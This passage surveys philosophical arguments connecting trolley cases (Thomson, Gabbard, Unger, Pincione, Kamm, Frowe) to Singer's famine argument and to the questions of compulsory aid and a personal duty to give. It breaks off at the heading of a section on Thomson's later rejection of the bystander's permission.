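# The Bystander at the Switch and Singer's Famine Argument: What Trolley Cases Imply about the Duty to Give

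## The case that compulsory aid is permissible if turning the trolley is

In the Bystander case, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a passer-by can throw a switch that turns a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Most people think the passer-by may throw it. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that affluent people act wrongly when they do not give to famine relief, because we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. His argument concerns what affluent people must give of their own money. Gabbard (2012), in *Famine, Affluence, and the Bystander at the Switch*, argued that people who approve of turning the trolley should also accept that it is permissible to take money from affluent people who refuse to give it, if the money would save lives. The text is a guest post on a philosophy blog,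 condensed from a chapter of Bradley Gabbard's dissertation.

### The argument in steps

With "you" standing for any affluent person, the argument runs:

1. You may turn the trolley from the five onto one man, Bob, and kill him. Gabbard takes this as his starting premise, since roughly 90% of people accept it.
2. If you and Bob changed places, Bob could permissibly turn the trolley onto you. This follows from the Principle of Moral Integrity: if we may force others to sacrifice some of their interests for a good, then, all else being equal, others may force us to sacrifice some of ours for the same good.
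3. Bob could also permissibly turn the trolley onto some of your possessions and destroy them to save the five. Here Gabbard uses the Principle of Sacrifice: if we may deprive a person of something important to achieve an end, we may deprive the same person of something less important to achieve the same end. He assumes that most collections of goods matter less than their owner's life.
4. Bob could permissibly redistribute your possessions to save five lives, where before he would have destroyed them. This is the Principle of Redistribution: if we may destroy an object to achieve a good, we may redistribute it to achieve the same good.
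5. The affluent stand in a relevantly similar position towards the world's poorest people, because they can always choose between redistributing goods and letting innocent people die.
6. So others may redistribute your goods to save people who are dying of poverty, and a policy of compulsory aid would be justifiable.

All three principles apply only when the circumstances are relevantly similar. Gabbard only sketches his argument that poverty resembles the switch case, and whether it does is a large subject of its own.

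The Principle of Moral Integrity is meant to prevent readers from approving of turning the trolley while they picture a stranger on the side track, then objecting when the loss would be their own. It may seem unnecessary because the argument could be made about Bob's possessions alone.

The argument concludes that others may make you give your money away. When a reader of the post asked whether it failed to show that you must give the money yourself, Gabbard agreed, and mentioned a separate argument for a duty to give. It can be permissible to impose a sacrifice on someone who has no duty to make it. Most people think the bystander may send the trolley at the man on the side track, even though he has no duty to throw himself under it. Gabbard also did not recommend a policy. He wrote that whether compulsory aid would be wise depends on many other considerations.

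Some philosophers reject the premise that turning the trolley is permissible. Jessica Flanigan rejects it in *The Trolley Non-Problem* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, drawing on a later argument of Thomson's. But she grants that one could perhaps send the trolley over Bob's toe or his iPod. That concession still supports part of the argument, because the Principle of Redistribution requires only that destroying property be permissible.

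### From destroying property to using it

If turning the trolley onto you is permissible, it seems safe to infer that turning it onto your car is too, because the loss comes about in the same way. The inference can fail when the manner of the loss changes. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, Kamm (2016) imagines that the fall would only paralyse his legs. She holds that pushing him would still be wrong, although turning the trolley onto another man and killing him would be permissible. So permission to inflict a greater harm in one way doesn't always imply permission to inflict a lesser harm in another. Gabbard can accommodate this by holding the manner fixed when he applies the Principle of Sacrifice, but then the Principle of Redistribution alone has to justify the change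 of manner.

That principle is attractive because the owner loses the car either way, and selling it to buy medicine at least does someone some good. But the car plays a different part in the two rescues. When the trolley crushes it on the side track, the five would have been just as safe had the track been empty, whereas buying the medicine depends on having the car to sell. Many philosophers appeal to this difference, between harming as a side effect and using as a means, to explain why one may turn the trolley but may not push the man.

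A commenter on Gabbard's post, tomkow, argued the point using the Transplant case, in which a surgeon can save five patients only by killing one healthy person for organs. Tomkow reasoned that a human body is surely an object, so if we may destroy Bob with a trolley to save five, the Principle of Redistribution also permits us to destroy him and distribute his organs to save five. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, cites a study by John Mikhail in which 90% of a diverse group thought it permissible to divert the trolley and 92% thought it wrong to perform the transplant.

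Gabbard replied that the principle needs a limit, because one may do things to people's belongings that one may not do to the people. Suppose your bulldozer stands near the track, and I can drive it by remote control in front of the trolley. This will derail the trolley and save the five, but wreck the bulldozer. Gabbard assumed that this is permissible, whereas doing the same with your body would be the Footbridge case. He admitted that he did not yet know how to reword the principle. He also worried that whatever makes famine resemble the trolley might make the transplant resemble it too, though he pointed out that everyone who writes on trolley cases has some version of this problem.

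The bulldozer is a good example, and it changes the argument more than Gabbard noticed. The rescue needs the machine, so it clearly uses property as a means, and many readers will accept that. But anyone who does no longer needs the example of Bob, with its killing, its exchange of places and the step down from lives to goods. They can ask directly how much of a person's property a rescuer may use, and in what circumstances.

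Howard Nye's article raises another problem for Gabbard by arguing that turning the trolley and performing the transplant are morally equivalent. Nye changes the first case into the second through eleven alterations, each of which he thinks is as irrelevant as the victim's skin colour. If both acts are permissible, the Transplant case is no objection to the Principle of Redistribution, but harvesting organs is then permissible too. If both are wrong, as Nye is inclined to think, the first premise of Gabbard's argument is false.

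Philosophers disagree about whether a ban on using people as means extends to using what they own. Alexander, in *The Means Principle*, formulates the ban to cover a person's labour and talents as well as the body, so it could also apply to earnings. Jonathan Quong extends it to property that a person rightfully owns, but *The scope of the means principle* challenges this. Walen (2021), in *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology*, has to answer critics who cite cases where using someone's property benefits others and harms the owner. Pincione (1995), in *On the relative stringency of negative and positive moral duties*, takes up an older example of Kamm's in which the runaway trolley is a valuable antique that belongs to the man on the side track. Turning it still seems permissible, even though it infringes his property rights before it kills him, which suggests that property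 is less strongly protected than bodies.

Quong treats the ban on using people as resting on a prior account of who has rights to what. If he is right, opponents who object that compulsory aid uses rich people's money as a means must first show that the rich have a right to keep that money when others will die without it. The two sides are mostly arguing about whether the rich have that right.

### Stealing to save lives

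Gabbard thought his argument was new because Singer and Peter Unger had not argued for a policy of compulsory aid. He seems to be right about policy, but in *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) had already defended individual acts of taking from the rich, without basing that defense on the trolley case.

Unger begins with two cases. In the Yacht, an employee takes a billionaire's motor yacht without permission to rescue a woman from drowning before a hurricane arrives, and leaves the owner with a repair bill of over a million dollars after insurance. In the Account, an accountant secretly moves a million dollars from a billionaire's account to UNICEF. The billionaire never notices, and ten thousand fewer children die in the next few months. Most people approve of taking the yacht but disapprove of taking the money.

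Unger then looks for a moral difference that would justify the two reactions, and tests each candidate with a further case:

- Perhaps the accountant steals, while the employee merely takes. But in the Key, a tycoon refuses to lend an antique key that would open the door to a time bomb, and a pickpocket steals it. The key loses over a million dollars in value and dozens of people live. Most approve of the theft.
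- Perhaps money differs from property, since someone has to convert it into something useful. But people also approve when an employee writes a two-million-dollar cheque on the tycoon's account as a deposit on a rescue boat, knowing that most of it will go on damage.
- Perhaps it matters that the accountant imposes the loss as a means, while the damage to the yacht is a side effect. But in the Yacht Ferry, someone borrows an idle yacht to carry supplies to desperate people in a distant country, through straits whose rocks will damage it. The damage is a side effect here too, several hundred people live, and most disapprove.

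The Yacht Ferry bears directly on the Principle of Redistribution. According to Unger, people condemn the ferryman and excuse the pickpocket. If ordinary judgments about property depended on a distinction between means and side effects, they should do the opposite, because the pickpocket takes exactly the object that the rescue needs.

Unger's own explanation is what he calls futility thinking. When we know that vast numbers will suffer whatever we do, saving a few seems to make almost no difference, and we lose sight of the reason to save them. We see that reason again when someone's need is conspicuous or their danger is dramatic. To test this, Unger imagines a world in which almost everybody has lived decently for over seventy years. An explorer finds a remote Amazon village of fifty people, ten of whom will die within about a month from a disease that outsiders can treat. Nobody believes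 the explorer's plea for help, so the explorer diverts a million dollars from a billionaire's account and saves the ten. Unger reports that most people approve of this theft, even though the owner is far from the scene and the stolen money saves no one until it has paid for medicine. They still approve if there are three such villages and the explorer can reach only one. Most disapprove when there are three hundred villages and nearly 3,000 others will die anyway.

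The theft and the number of lives saved are the same in each version. Only the number of people beyond help changes, and it is hard to see why that would make the ten less worth saving. This is the best evidence in the chapter, but it has two weaknesses. First, Unger gives only his own report of how most people respond, without survey figures. Second, with three hundred villages instead of one, the same excuse would cover three hundred thefts of a million, so a person who objects to the last case may be thinking of the owner. Unger recognises a related habit, which he calls repeatability thinking, and counts it among the distortions, but an owner who faced repeated thefts might disagree.

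The permission Unger defends is also narrower than Gabbard's. Unger concludes that such taking is morally good but leaves open whether anyone must do it; his argument for a duty to give concerns one's own property. He considers only cases in which the owner suffers nothing close to a truly serious loss. Gabbard's argument has no such limit. If killing is the benchmark, the Principle of Sacrifice covers anything that matters less than a life, including most of what an ordinary family owns.

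### Libertarian rights and the redirected recession

Many libertarians hold that negative duties (not to harm) outrank positive duties (to help), and that the law should reflect this ranking. Redistributive taxation then looks like harming some people to help others. In *The Trolley Problem as a Problem for Libertarians*, Guido Pincione (2007) replies that the bystander also harms one person to help others, and does so permissibly. Libertarians will want to call this a narrow exception. How narrow it is depends on why turning the trolley is permissible, and Pincione argues that an adequate explanation has two parts, both of which apply beyond trolley cases.

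One part of the case is an argument about advantage from Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Suppose that none of the six people yet knows where he or she will stand, and that each is equally likely to occupy any of the six places. If bystanders leave trolleys alone, only the person on the side track lives, so each of the six has a 1/6 chance of survival. If bystanders turn trolleys, the chance is 5/6. A policy of turning is therefore to the advantage of all six.

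By itself this explains too much, since people might also improve their chances by agreeing to compulsory transplants. Thomson answered that chance alone does not decide who will need organs, because how people live affects their health. She also argued that being grabbed off the street and cut up is a markedly worse death than organ failure after a long illness. Pincione objected in his 1995 paper that the appeal to worse ways of dying relies on the intuitions that the theory was supposed to explain.

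So he added a condition on causal structure from Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. The principle permits a lesser harm that results from the greater good itself, or from a means whose "flip side" is the greater good. When the trolley rolls away from the five, its being elsewhere constitutes their safety from it rather than causing that safety as a later effect, and the same movement kills the one. In the Footbridge case, by contrast, the trolley's collision with the man causes the five to be safe.

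Pincione then treats the state as a bystander to a recession it did not cause. By paying unemployment benefits, the state can "redirect" the recession from people who would lose their livelihoods to taxpayers, whose losses are smaller because an extra dollar matters less to those who have more. Before people know who will lose their jobs, such a policy is to everyone's advantage. In the 1995 paper, Pincione describes most of us as members of many such "mutual aid groups", including the rich if nobody could have foreseen their wealth at some earlier time. A legal system that followed the moral principles of the switch case would therefore permit a kind of redistribution that libertarians oppose.

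Pincione notes that if turning the trolley is justified because it maximises everyone's chances, a bystander who leaves the switch alone fails to do what was to everyone's advantage, so the theory seems to imply a duty to turn. Thomson denied that there is such a duty. For a libertarian who wants law to mirror morality, a duty would be a bigger problem than a permission.

Pincione criticises an argument for libertarianism but leaves room for the doctrine itself. In 1995 he sketched a defence of it, arguing that laws deter, set precedents and affect how efficiently people use resources, while a single choice at an imaginary switch does none of this. A legislature could therefore have good reason to forbid what a lone bystander may do. In his 2007 article, he accordingly advises libertarians to drop the assumption that law must mirror the weights of moral duties. He also allows them to reply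 more directly that one can literally redirect a trolley but not a recession, and he concedes that many ordinary redistributive policies arguably benefit people who face no threat.

Kamm agrees that the bystander may turn the trolley, but thinks the analogy with taxation is mistaken. One of her objections is that Pincione has chosen the wrong case. Suppose that five people near a rich man will die unless someone takes five dollars from the wallet beside him, and that he does not wish to donate. Kamm thinks a bystander may take the money, even though neither of Pincione's conditions needs to hold. The taking is a mere causal means to the rescue, and the policy need not be to the rich man's advantage, since he may be at no risk of ever needing such help. On her account, the taking is permissible presumably because the rich man has a duty to help and is not fulfilling it.

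Gabbard wanted to establish a permission to take without first establishing a duty to give, but in Kamm's example the permission depends on the duty. Where the sum is so large, or the benefit so modest, that the rich man has no duty to give it, she suggests that others may impose the cost on him only in a way that meets conditions like Pincione's.

Taxation does not seem to meet these conditions. Kamm observes that the state ordinarily collects the tax first and uses it to pay the subsidy, so the loss is a means to the benefit, as in the Footbridge case. Pincione, commenting on her essay, answered that the order could be different. The legislature could enact subsidies that do the good, and a constitutional rule could then require taxes to follow. Kamm replies that the subsidies would still be only a cause of people's becoming better off, and one that also harms others. She compares them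 to a bomb that drives the trolley away from the five but also kills a bystander. Her principle forbids setting off the bomb, even though the bystander's death does not help to save anyone.

Kamm also suggests, on Pincione's behalf, that receiving a subsidy might itself be a rescue from the recession. Providing the subsidy would then be like sliding a turntable under the five and rotating it, which carries them out of the trolley's path but dislodges rocks that kill someone else. Kamm is inclined to think that rotating the turntable can be permissible. She remains sceptical of the comparison, because a subsidy law merely causes people to have the money, and they are better off only once they have it.

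Much of this argument depends on a principle that Kamm has revised more than once and was still reconsidering in 2016. But she has another objection that doesn't require fine causal distinctions. She believes that the man on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, even though it will then kill the five. If taxation were like turning the trolley, taxpayers could rightly resist a tax that the state rightly imposed, and the state could not punish them for it. Kamm thinks this view of taxation is unacceptable, and so a reason to doubt the analogy. The objection also applies to Gabbard, because a permission to take money that leaves the owner free to hide it or take it back is much weaker than what people ordinarily mean by compulsory aid.

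Kamm does allow that a permissible killing can sometimes be replaced by a use of the person that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose a bystander is about to turn the trolley onto a man, and discovers that she could instead topple him in front of it, which would stop the trolley and only paralyse his legs. Toppling him becomes permissible as a substitute for killing him. Gabbard's inference from killing to taking is somewhat similar, and it is sound in an actual trolley case. If Bob could permissibly send the trolley over you, but could save the five by using your bulldozer instead, you would have little ground to complain. But nobody is about to permissibly kill affluent taxpayers to relieve poverty, so taxing them would not be a substitute for killing them.

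### Taking without a trolley

Thomson had defended a permission to take property decades earlier, on grounds that do not depend on the switch case. Her 1977 article *Some Ruminations on Rights* responds to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which holds that a government violates its citizens' rights when it taxes them for redistribution. She agrees with Nozick that producing more good does not by itself justify an act, even if we count infringements of rights among the bad results. If a villain threatens to kill five people unless you kill Charles, your refusal will lead to more killings, but you still may not kill Charles.

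Thomson denies that rights are absolute. We *infringe* a right when we bring about something the holder has a right should not happen, and we *violate* it only if we also act wrongly. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, while you are out of town. Thomson thinks we may break the box and take the drug. We must afterwards offer to pay at least part of the cost, which shows that we infringe your rights, but we do not violate them.

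Suppose we telephone you and you refuse. Thomson thinks whether we may go ahead depends on how much you value the things. If you value them little, refusing would be indecent and we may go ahead against your wishes, just as we could snap your toothpick to save a life. If you value them immensely, and for no morally suspect reason, we must leave them alone, as with the last remaining photograph of your dead mother. She favours the view that a right grows more stringent the more its holder values the thing it protects. On that view, the tycoon's attachment to his antique key would count against Unger's pickpocket, unless the attachment were disreputable.

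Thomson holds that killing you to save the child would be wrong, since your right not to be killed is far more stringent than your rights over a box. So a person can reject the trolley premise entirely and still allow others to take property from an unwilling owner to save a life. This seems a much better foundation for compulsory aid than Gabbard's. It also supports less compulsory aid, because it justifies taking property only when the owner loses little and a life is at stake.

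Thomson applies it to taxation by imagining a state of eleven people, one of whom will die without a certain drug. Eight of the others want to help and could supply the drug between them, but they would have barely enough left for themselves. The remaining two have plenty and refuse to help. On Nozick's view, the eight must either supply the drug themselves or let the eleventh die. Thomson has Nozick ask how the eight can presume to take from the two when they can meet the need themselves.

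Thomson finds the question hard, but she answers that a community acts indecently if it leaves a vital need unmet when it could meet that need without burdening anyone much. Meeting the need is therefore a common project, and fairness requires that everyone share the burden. For the same reason, the rescuers need only reimburse the owner of the drug in the locked box until his share of the cost equals theirs. Thomson confines the argument to needs, and says that taxing people simply to reduce inequality is a wholly different matter. She also makes the sick person a fellow citizen, though she admits that she has no very clear idea how that matters. It matters a great deal for aid to the global poor, because a project that citizens must carry out together does not obviously extend to people outside the state.

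### An option with no victim

In *An Alternative Trolley Problem*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Jason Brennan questions whether the options are complete, but does not dispute Gabbard's principles. He adds a third setting to the switch. If you do nothing, the five die. If you pull the switch one way, Bob dies. If you pull it the other way, everyone lives and world GDP doubles. Brennan says it would then be obviously wrong to choose either of the first two options. He thinks open immigration comes close to being the third. He reports that economists who estimate the losses from immigration restrictions tend to conclude that abolishing them could nearly double world GDP, with the largest gains going to the world's poor. He thinks government aid, by contrast, has little history of success and often pays for a dictator's lavish airport and guns.

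The objection is right that harming someone for the sake of a rescue stops being permissible when the rescuer could save the same people without harming anybody, and Gabbard's principles do not mention alternatives. The application to open borders is weaker, because Brennan claims only that most people would gain, which is less than the imaginary switch would achieve, and the five on the track include people too sick or too poor to move. The options also depend on who is choosing. A legislature that can tax can also open its borders, so the objection has real force against compulsory aid as government policy. Unger's accountant can do nothing about borders, so the third setting is not available to a person in that position, at least until governments choose it.

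Brennan's verdict also goes further than a defender of property might like. Gabbard claimed only that others may act for the world's poor at your expense. Brennan says that doing nothing is impermissible when the better option is available, so governments that keep their borders closed have a duty to act.

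## The case that whoever may turn the trolley must also give

Gabbard's argument covers what other people may do with an affluent person's money but doesn't settle what the owner must do with it. Two other arguments derive duties from the case of a bystander at a switch. In chapter 6 of *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger argues that if you may impose a loss on somebody else to save lives, you must accept a much smaller loss yourself to save many more. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, Frowe (2018) argues that a bystander who may turn the trolley ordinarily has a duty to turn it.

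### Bob's car and Ray's savings

In Unger's Envelope case, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100, and you correctly believe that unless you send it, over thirty more children will die soon. You throw the letter away. Most people think you did nothing wrong. Yet they condemn a motorist who drives away from a wounded trespasser because the man's blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the seats of a vintage car. Helping the trespasser would cost over fifty times as much as answering UNICEF's letter, and only his leg is at stake.

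Unger uses a figure of about $3 per life saved for convenience. He later raises it to about $200, and argues that affluent people would have to give even if saving each life cost many thousands of dollars.

In Chapter 6, Unger considers a larger loss to the giver. Bob, a 70-year-old engineer, has put almost all of his $3 million into a rare Bugatti that he cannot insure, and has only $3,000 left. He parks it just beyond the end of a trolley track and finds a switch nearby. A runaway trolley is heading for a child. If Bob throws the switch, the trolley will take an empty branch, roll past the end of the rails and wreck his car. He would then have to work for five more years and live frugally after that. Bob leaves the switch alone, the child dies, and he retires in comfort. Unger reports that everyone finds his conduct monstrous.

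In Ray's Big Request, an accountant of the same age and wealth learns from UNICEF how much each thousand dollars can do for the world's neediest children. UNICEF asks him for 99% of what he has, which would leave him $30,000. Ray gives nothing, and thousands more children die than would have died if he had agreed. People new to the case judge him leniently.

Ray would have kept ten times as much money as Bob, and his refusal led to thousands of deaths instead of one. Unger admits, in Ray's favor, that a normal person would find it psychologically easy to throw the switch but very hard to send away 99% of their savings. He thinks this doesn't make Ray's refusal morally any better, and he attributes our leniency to distorted habits of thought, including the futility thinking that he also blames for our reactions to theft.

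Unger then argues that most of his readers, who are younger than Ray and have years of earnings ahead, could give away 51% of their assets and 20% of their income and still lose less than Ray would have lost. He concludes that a typical well-off person who gives less than this lives a seriously immoral life. He allows that Ray had clearer information than most of us and was asked directly. But UNICEF had already sent similar information to millions of Americans, and nearly all of them gave nothing.

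Singer (1999), in *The Singer Solution to World Poverty*, retold Bob's story for readers of *The New York Times Magazine*. He considered the reply that only Bob can save the child on the track, while hundreds of millions of people could send $200 to an aid agency. So he imagined more owners of vintage cars, from Carol and Dave to Ziggy, who could each save a child by throwing a switch but chose to save their car instead. He thought their choices would not excuse Bob's.

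Singer also asked whether Bob must throw the switch if he would lose not only his car but also his big toe, his foot or his whole leg. He invited readers to decide what sacrifice they would demand of Bob and convert it into dollars, and guessed that for most middle-class Americans the amount could easily be nearer $200,000 than $200. His own rule was that people should give away whatever they spend on luxuries. He put necessities at about $30,000 a year for an American household, so a household earning $50,000 should give close to $20,000, and one earning $100,000 should give $70,000.

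Bob's Bugatti has a trolley and a switch, but it is closer to Singer's Pond case than to the Bystander case, because nobody stands on the side track and the loss falls on the person who throws the switch. In Pond, you can save a drowning child by muddying your clothes, whereas Bob's loss is enormous. You can condemn Bob and still think that nobody may ever turn a trolley onto a stranger. To derive a duty from the bystander's permission, Unger needs a principle that connects the losses we may impose with the losses we must bear.

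### Two principles of ethical integrity

Unger states two such principles. Both apply when you may impose losses on others to significantly reduce the serious losses that people suffer overall. Under the Reasonable Principle of Ethical Integrity, it is then seriously wrong, other things being nearly equal, to refuse an *equal or smaller* loss yourself when accepting it would reduce serious losses by at least as much. The Weak Principle of Ethical Integrity covers only cases in which your own loss would be *much* smaller and the reduction *much* greater. Unger counts death and the loss of a limb as serious losses, but almost no loss of money, however large.

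Unlike Gabbard's Principle of Moral Integrity, these principles concern what we must do to ourselves, not what others may do to us.

He applies the Weak Principle to a story called From the Trolley through the Envelope. In May, you turn a trolley from six people onto one, who dies. In June, UNICEF asks you for $100, you send nothing, and thirty more children die. You were willing to cause a stranger's death to save a net five lives, but you would not spend $100 to save thirty. If the Weak Principle is true, you cannot have acted permissibly in both months.

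Unger thinks you acted wrongly in June. But an absolute pacifist could say that you should not have killed anyone in May, and that it remains open whether you had to donate in June. Anyone who would refuse to turn the trolley can make this reply.

Unger therefore replaces the killing with a milder harm. In Your Destruction of Bob's Bugatti, you throw the switch while Bob looks at wild flowers, sending the trolley into his car to save a child. Almost everyone approves. In Your Destruction of Bob's Bugatti and His Leg, two children are on the main track and Bob has caught his foot in the side track. If you throw the switch, the trolley will cut off his leg and then destroy his car. Unger reports that most people still approve. For readers who hesitate, he suggests twenty children instead of two.

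If you may make Bob lose a leg and his life savings to save two children, the Weak Principle implies that you must accept a purely financial loss to save many more. Unger sets the threshold at three children. Three is not obviously many more than two, but this matters little, because an affluent person who gave away nearly everything could save far more than three. Unger concludes that it is seriously wrong not to send nearly all your wealth, about as soon as possible, to organisations like UNICEF and Oxfam.

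This argument relies heavily on the injury to Bob's leg. If a reader rejects turning the trolley whenever it would injure someone, and accepts only destroying the car, the Weak Principle requires a loss much smaller than Bob's $3 million. That is easily enough to make throwing away UNICEF's letter wrong, but it does not support a duty to give up nearly everything. The size of the duty depends on how much damage the reader would let the trolley do, so someone who would let it destroy nothing more valuable than an iPod would owe, by this argument, only a small fraction of an iPod's price.

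### How much Unger asks

Unger also tries to specify where giving may stop. He proposes that it is seriously wrong not to prevent early deaths as long as you would remain "at least very modestly well off". The lower limit of being that well off is Bob's condition after he loses his leg and his savings. Bob can still see, hear and get about on crutches, he lives in a free country, and he is much better off than the millions of people who went blind in childhood for lack of vitamin A.

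Healthy people should give until a further gift would reduce the good they can do overall. They may, for instance, spend enough on their appearance to keep earning money. But anyone who owns a nice home or car, or takes costly holidays, is keeping too much. Parents must meet their children's basic needs, but should send them to an adequate public school and give what they save on private school fees to charity. A professor of corporate law should probably leave the university for a top firm and donate most of the higher salary. An established philosopher who cannot earn more elsewhere should move from metaphysics to applied ethics.

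The Reasonable Principle has harsher consequences. If you may turn the trolley from six people onto a stranger, you must also turn it onto yourself when that is the only way to save them. Unger accepts this and defends it with a case that the philosopher Keith DeRose suggested, in which a switch has three settings. If you leave the switch alone, the trolley will kill thirty children. The other settings send it down a branch where it will kill six children, or one where it will kill only you. Unger finds it implausible that you may let the thirty die or that you may kill the six, so he concludes that you must turn the trolley onto yourself. He then removes the option with thirty children and holds that nothing important has changed. He uses a similar case with six settings to argue that you must die to save just two.

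Someone who thinks that nobody has to die for strangers will not accept the elimination. If you may decline to kill yourself, turning the trolley from thirty children onto six is arguably the best remaining choice. Kamm (1998) makes a related point in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*. If turning the trolley onto a stranger but not onto yourself already violates Unger's principle, you might as well violate it by turning the trolley from six people onto three, which at least reduces the number harmed. Thomson later reasoned in reverse that because you have no duty to die for the five, you may not make someone else die for them.

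Many philosophers would take Unger's result to refute his premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* uses a duty to die for just two other people as an example of how consequentialism, the view that one must always produce the best outcome, seems to demand too much. Unger himself is most confident of his least demanding conclusions, and he points out that hardly any affluent person will ever have to choose between their own life and the lives of two others.

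### Whether people may favour themselves

A common explanation of why the man on the side track need not throw himself under the trolley is that each of us has an *agent-relative prerogative*, a permission to give our own interests more weight than other people's. If we have this permission, we may sometimes impose greater losses on strangers than we must bear ourselves, so the Reasonable Principle is false.

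The Weak Principle is harder to avoid. Suppose you may count your own losses *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. You must bear a loss *c* to prevent a harm *h* only if *h* is greater than *M* × *c*. If *M* is 10, you need not die to save six people, since 6 is less than 10. But you give no extra weight to a stranger's life, so you may still turn the trolley onto a stranger to save the six.

Let *L* be a loss that you may impose on a stranger, and *H* the harm that you would prevent by imposing it. *H* must be at least as great as *L*, and probably several times as great, because harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help. Suppose that you could instead prevent ten times the harm by bearing a tenth of the loss yourself. The harm prevented would then be at least 100 times your loss, so *M* would have to be at least 100 to excuse you. Ray would need a much larger *M*, because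 his choice is between thousands of lives and a comfortable retirement.

But a prerogative need not work like a multiplier. Perhaps nobody has to make a sacrifice above a certain size, however much good it would do. The permission to take Bob's leg would not help us find that limit, but our reaction to Bob's Bugatti does. If Bob must lose his whole retirement fund to save one child, the limit is higher than that.

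A defender of the affluent could reply that Bob faces this loss once, in an emergency, and keeps his salary afterwards. Unger wants donors to give up most of their savings, then a large part of each year's income, and sometimes a career they enjoy. If Bob had sacrificed his Bugatti and a month later refused to sacrifice his wages to stop another trolley, it is much less clear that everyone would call him a monster.

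Some of Kamm's judgments support Unger about money but not about lives. She would let the man on the side track send the trolley back. But if someone redirected a threat from people in Africa so that it damaged only her bank account, Kamm does not believe that she could send it back. If she is right, people may impose harms on others to protect their own lives that they may not impose to protect their money. This also weakens her later objection about taxpayers who resist a tax, because they stand to lose only money.

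The Weak Principle has another weakness, unrelated to self-interest. If you may turn the trolley, saving the five is important enough to justify killing one person. It does not follow that you must save them, and in 1990 Thomson denied that you must. If you may decline to save five people when you could do so without sacrificing anything, it is odd that permission to turn the trolley should give you a duty to save people at considerable expense.

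### Whether the bystander must turn the trolley

Frowe denies that turning is optional. A person has a *lesser-evil justification* for causing harm when doing so would prevent a harm so much greater that causing the lesser one is permissible. Frowe's Requirement Thesis is that anyone with such a justification for harming some people for the sake of others must ordinarily act on it.

Her argument treats the bystander as a rescuer. We ordinarily have a duty to rescue people in danger, unless the rescue would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate somebody's rights. The bystander only has to move a switch, so the sacrifice is small. The trolley will kill a man who has a right not to be killed, but if turning it is permissible, as Thomson agreed in 1990, then in Thomson's terms it infringes that right without violating it. Neither exception applies, so the bystander must turn the trolley.

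One reply is that turning the trolley does burden the bystander, because it makes her a killer, and that this is too much to demand of anyone. This is somewhat plausible for real people, who might live with the memory for decades. But if the burden is psychological, it varies from person to person, and a bystander who doesn't expect to be troubled afterward would still have a duty to turn.

Other critics reply that the reasons for and against turning may be too different in kind to balance exactly. If they did balance exactly, any small addition would settle the matter, so saving the five and also a sixth person's leg would be a duty even though saving the five alone was optional. Few people who regard turning as optional think it becomes a duty that easily. Similarly, a woman who cannot decide between a job abroad and a life near her parents may remain undecided after the employer adds a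 modest bonus. If saving five and not killing one compare in this way, turning might be optional over a wide range, say from three lives to eighteen, and a duty when a hundred lives are at stake.

This seems a plausible account of what most people believe about the switch.

It would limit Frowe's thesis to cases where the numbers are large, unless she shows that the two reasons can be weighed against each other precisely.

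*Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), a chapter in a volume edited by Hallvard Lillehammer, defends the verdict that turning is permissible but not a duty, and begins with the crucial premise of Frowe's argument. Gordon-Solmon's *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023) also responds to Frowe.

The duty to give depends less on this dispute than one might expect. If turning is optional, that is probably because the man on the side track has a right not to be killed, and a donor infringes nobody's rights. So one can consistently hold that the bystander may walk away, but that someone who could save five people without sacrificing anything or hurting anyone must do so. If Frowe is right, the case for giving is stronger still, because a small expense could hardly outweigh a reason to save five people that is strong enough to require killing an innocent man.

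### What a rescuer must pay

The bystander loses nothing by turning the trolley, whereas a donor gives up money for every rescue. Frowe's argument therefore yields a duty to give only up to the point where the sacrifice becomes too great, and the switch case does not help us find that point. In *Self-Defense, Necessary Force, and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*, an interview with Rhodes, Frowe said she could have a duty to save a drowning person if it meant wet clothes, mild hypothermia or even a broken arm, but not if it meant losing her leg.

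Frowe doubts that a prerogative to favour oneself explains this limit on the duty to save people. If you can save either Alice from losing both legs or Ben from losing one, you should save Alice. But if the choice is between Alice's two legs and one of your own, you may save your own. The usual explanation is that your leg has special importance for you. Frowe argues that if people could give their own interests extra weight, that weight would also help to justify harming others to protect themselves, and she thinks the arguments for such a justification fail.

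Frowe (2026) argues in *Help!* that a duty to rescue is a duty to make yourself useful to other people, and that it has limits because people are not mere tools for the greater good. She develops this into a general theory that closely connects our right to refuse to save people with the wrongness of forcing us to save them. Gabbard treated the two separately.

The implications of Frowe's limit for money are less clear. Losing $100 is a much smaller burden than breaking an arm, so her examples suggest that you must answer UNICEF's letter with a donation, if donating counts as a rescue. Bob's $3 million is a harder case. Almost everyone thinks he must sacrifice it for one child, though many of the same people would not demand his leg. Perhaps a leg is worth more to its owner than a fortune. Or perhaps our bodies have a protection that our property lacks, as Gabbard's bulldozer case suggested.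 If so, a limit based on not being used as a tool might leave most of an affluent person's savings unprotected.

Frowe's examples also concern a single rescue, whereas a donor can save another life every month. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer says that such constant opportunities to help would make morality extremely demanding if the sacrifice involved and our autonomy did not permit us to pursue our own plans. He concludes that, even with those permissions, many people must help at least as much over their lives as they would have if they had been effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with the time and money they give.

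According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer holds that the sacrifice a rescue requires may justify saving nobody without justifying saving the smaller of two groups. If the same rule applies to money, a donor who could permissibly have kept $1,000 may still act wrongly by giving it to a charity that saves fewer lives with it than another would.

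## The case that no one may make another person pay for a rescue

Gabbard's argument starts from the judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley. Thomson gave up that judgment in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), where she held that the bystander must let the five die, because turning the trolley makes another person bear the harm of the bystander's good deed. If she is right, Gabbard's first premise is false, and Frowe's argument that the bystander must turn the trolley fails at its first step.

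### Three settings on the switch

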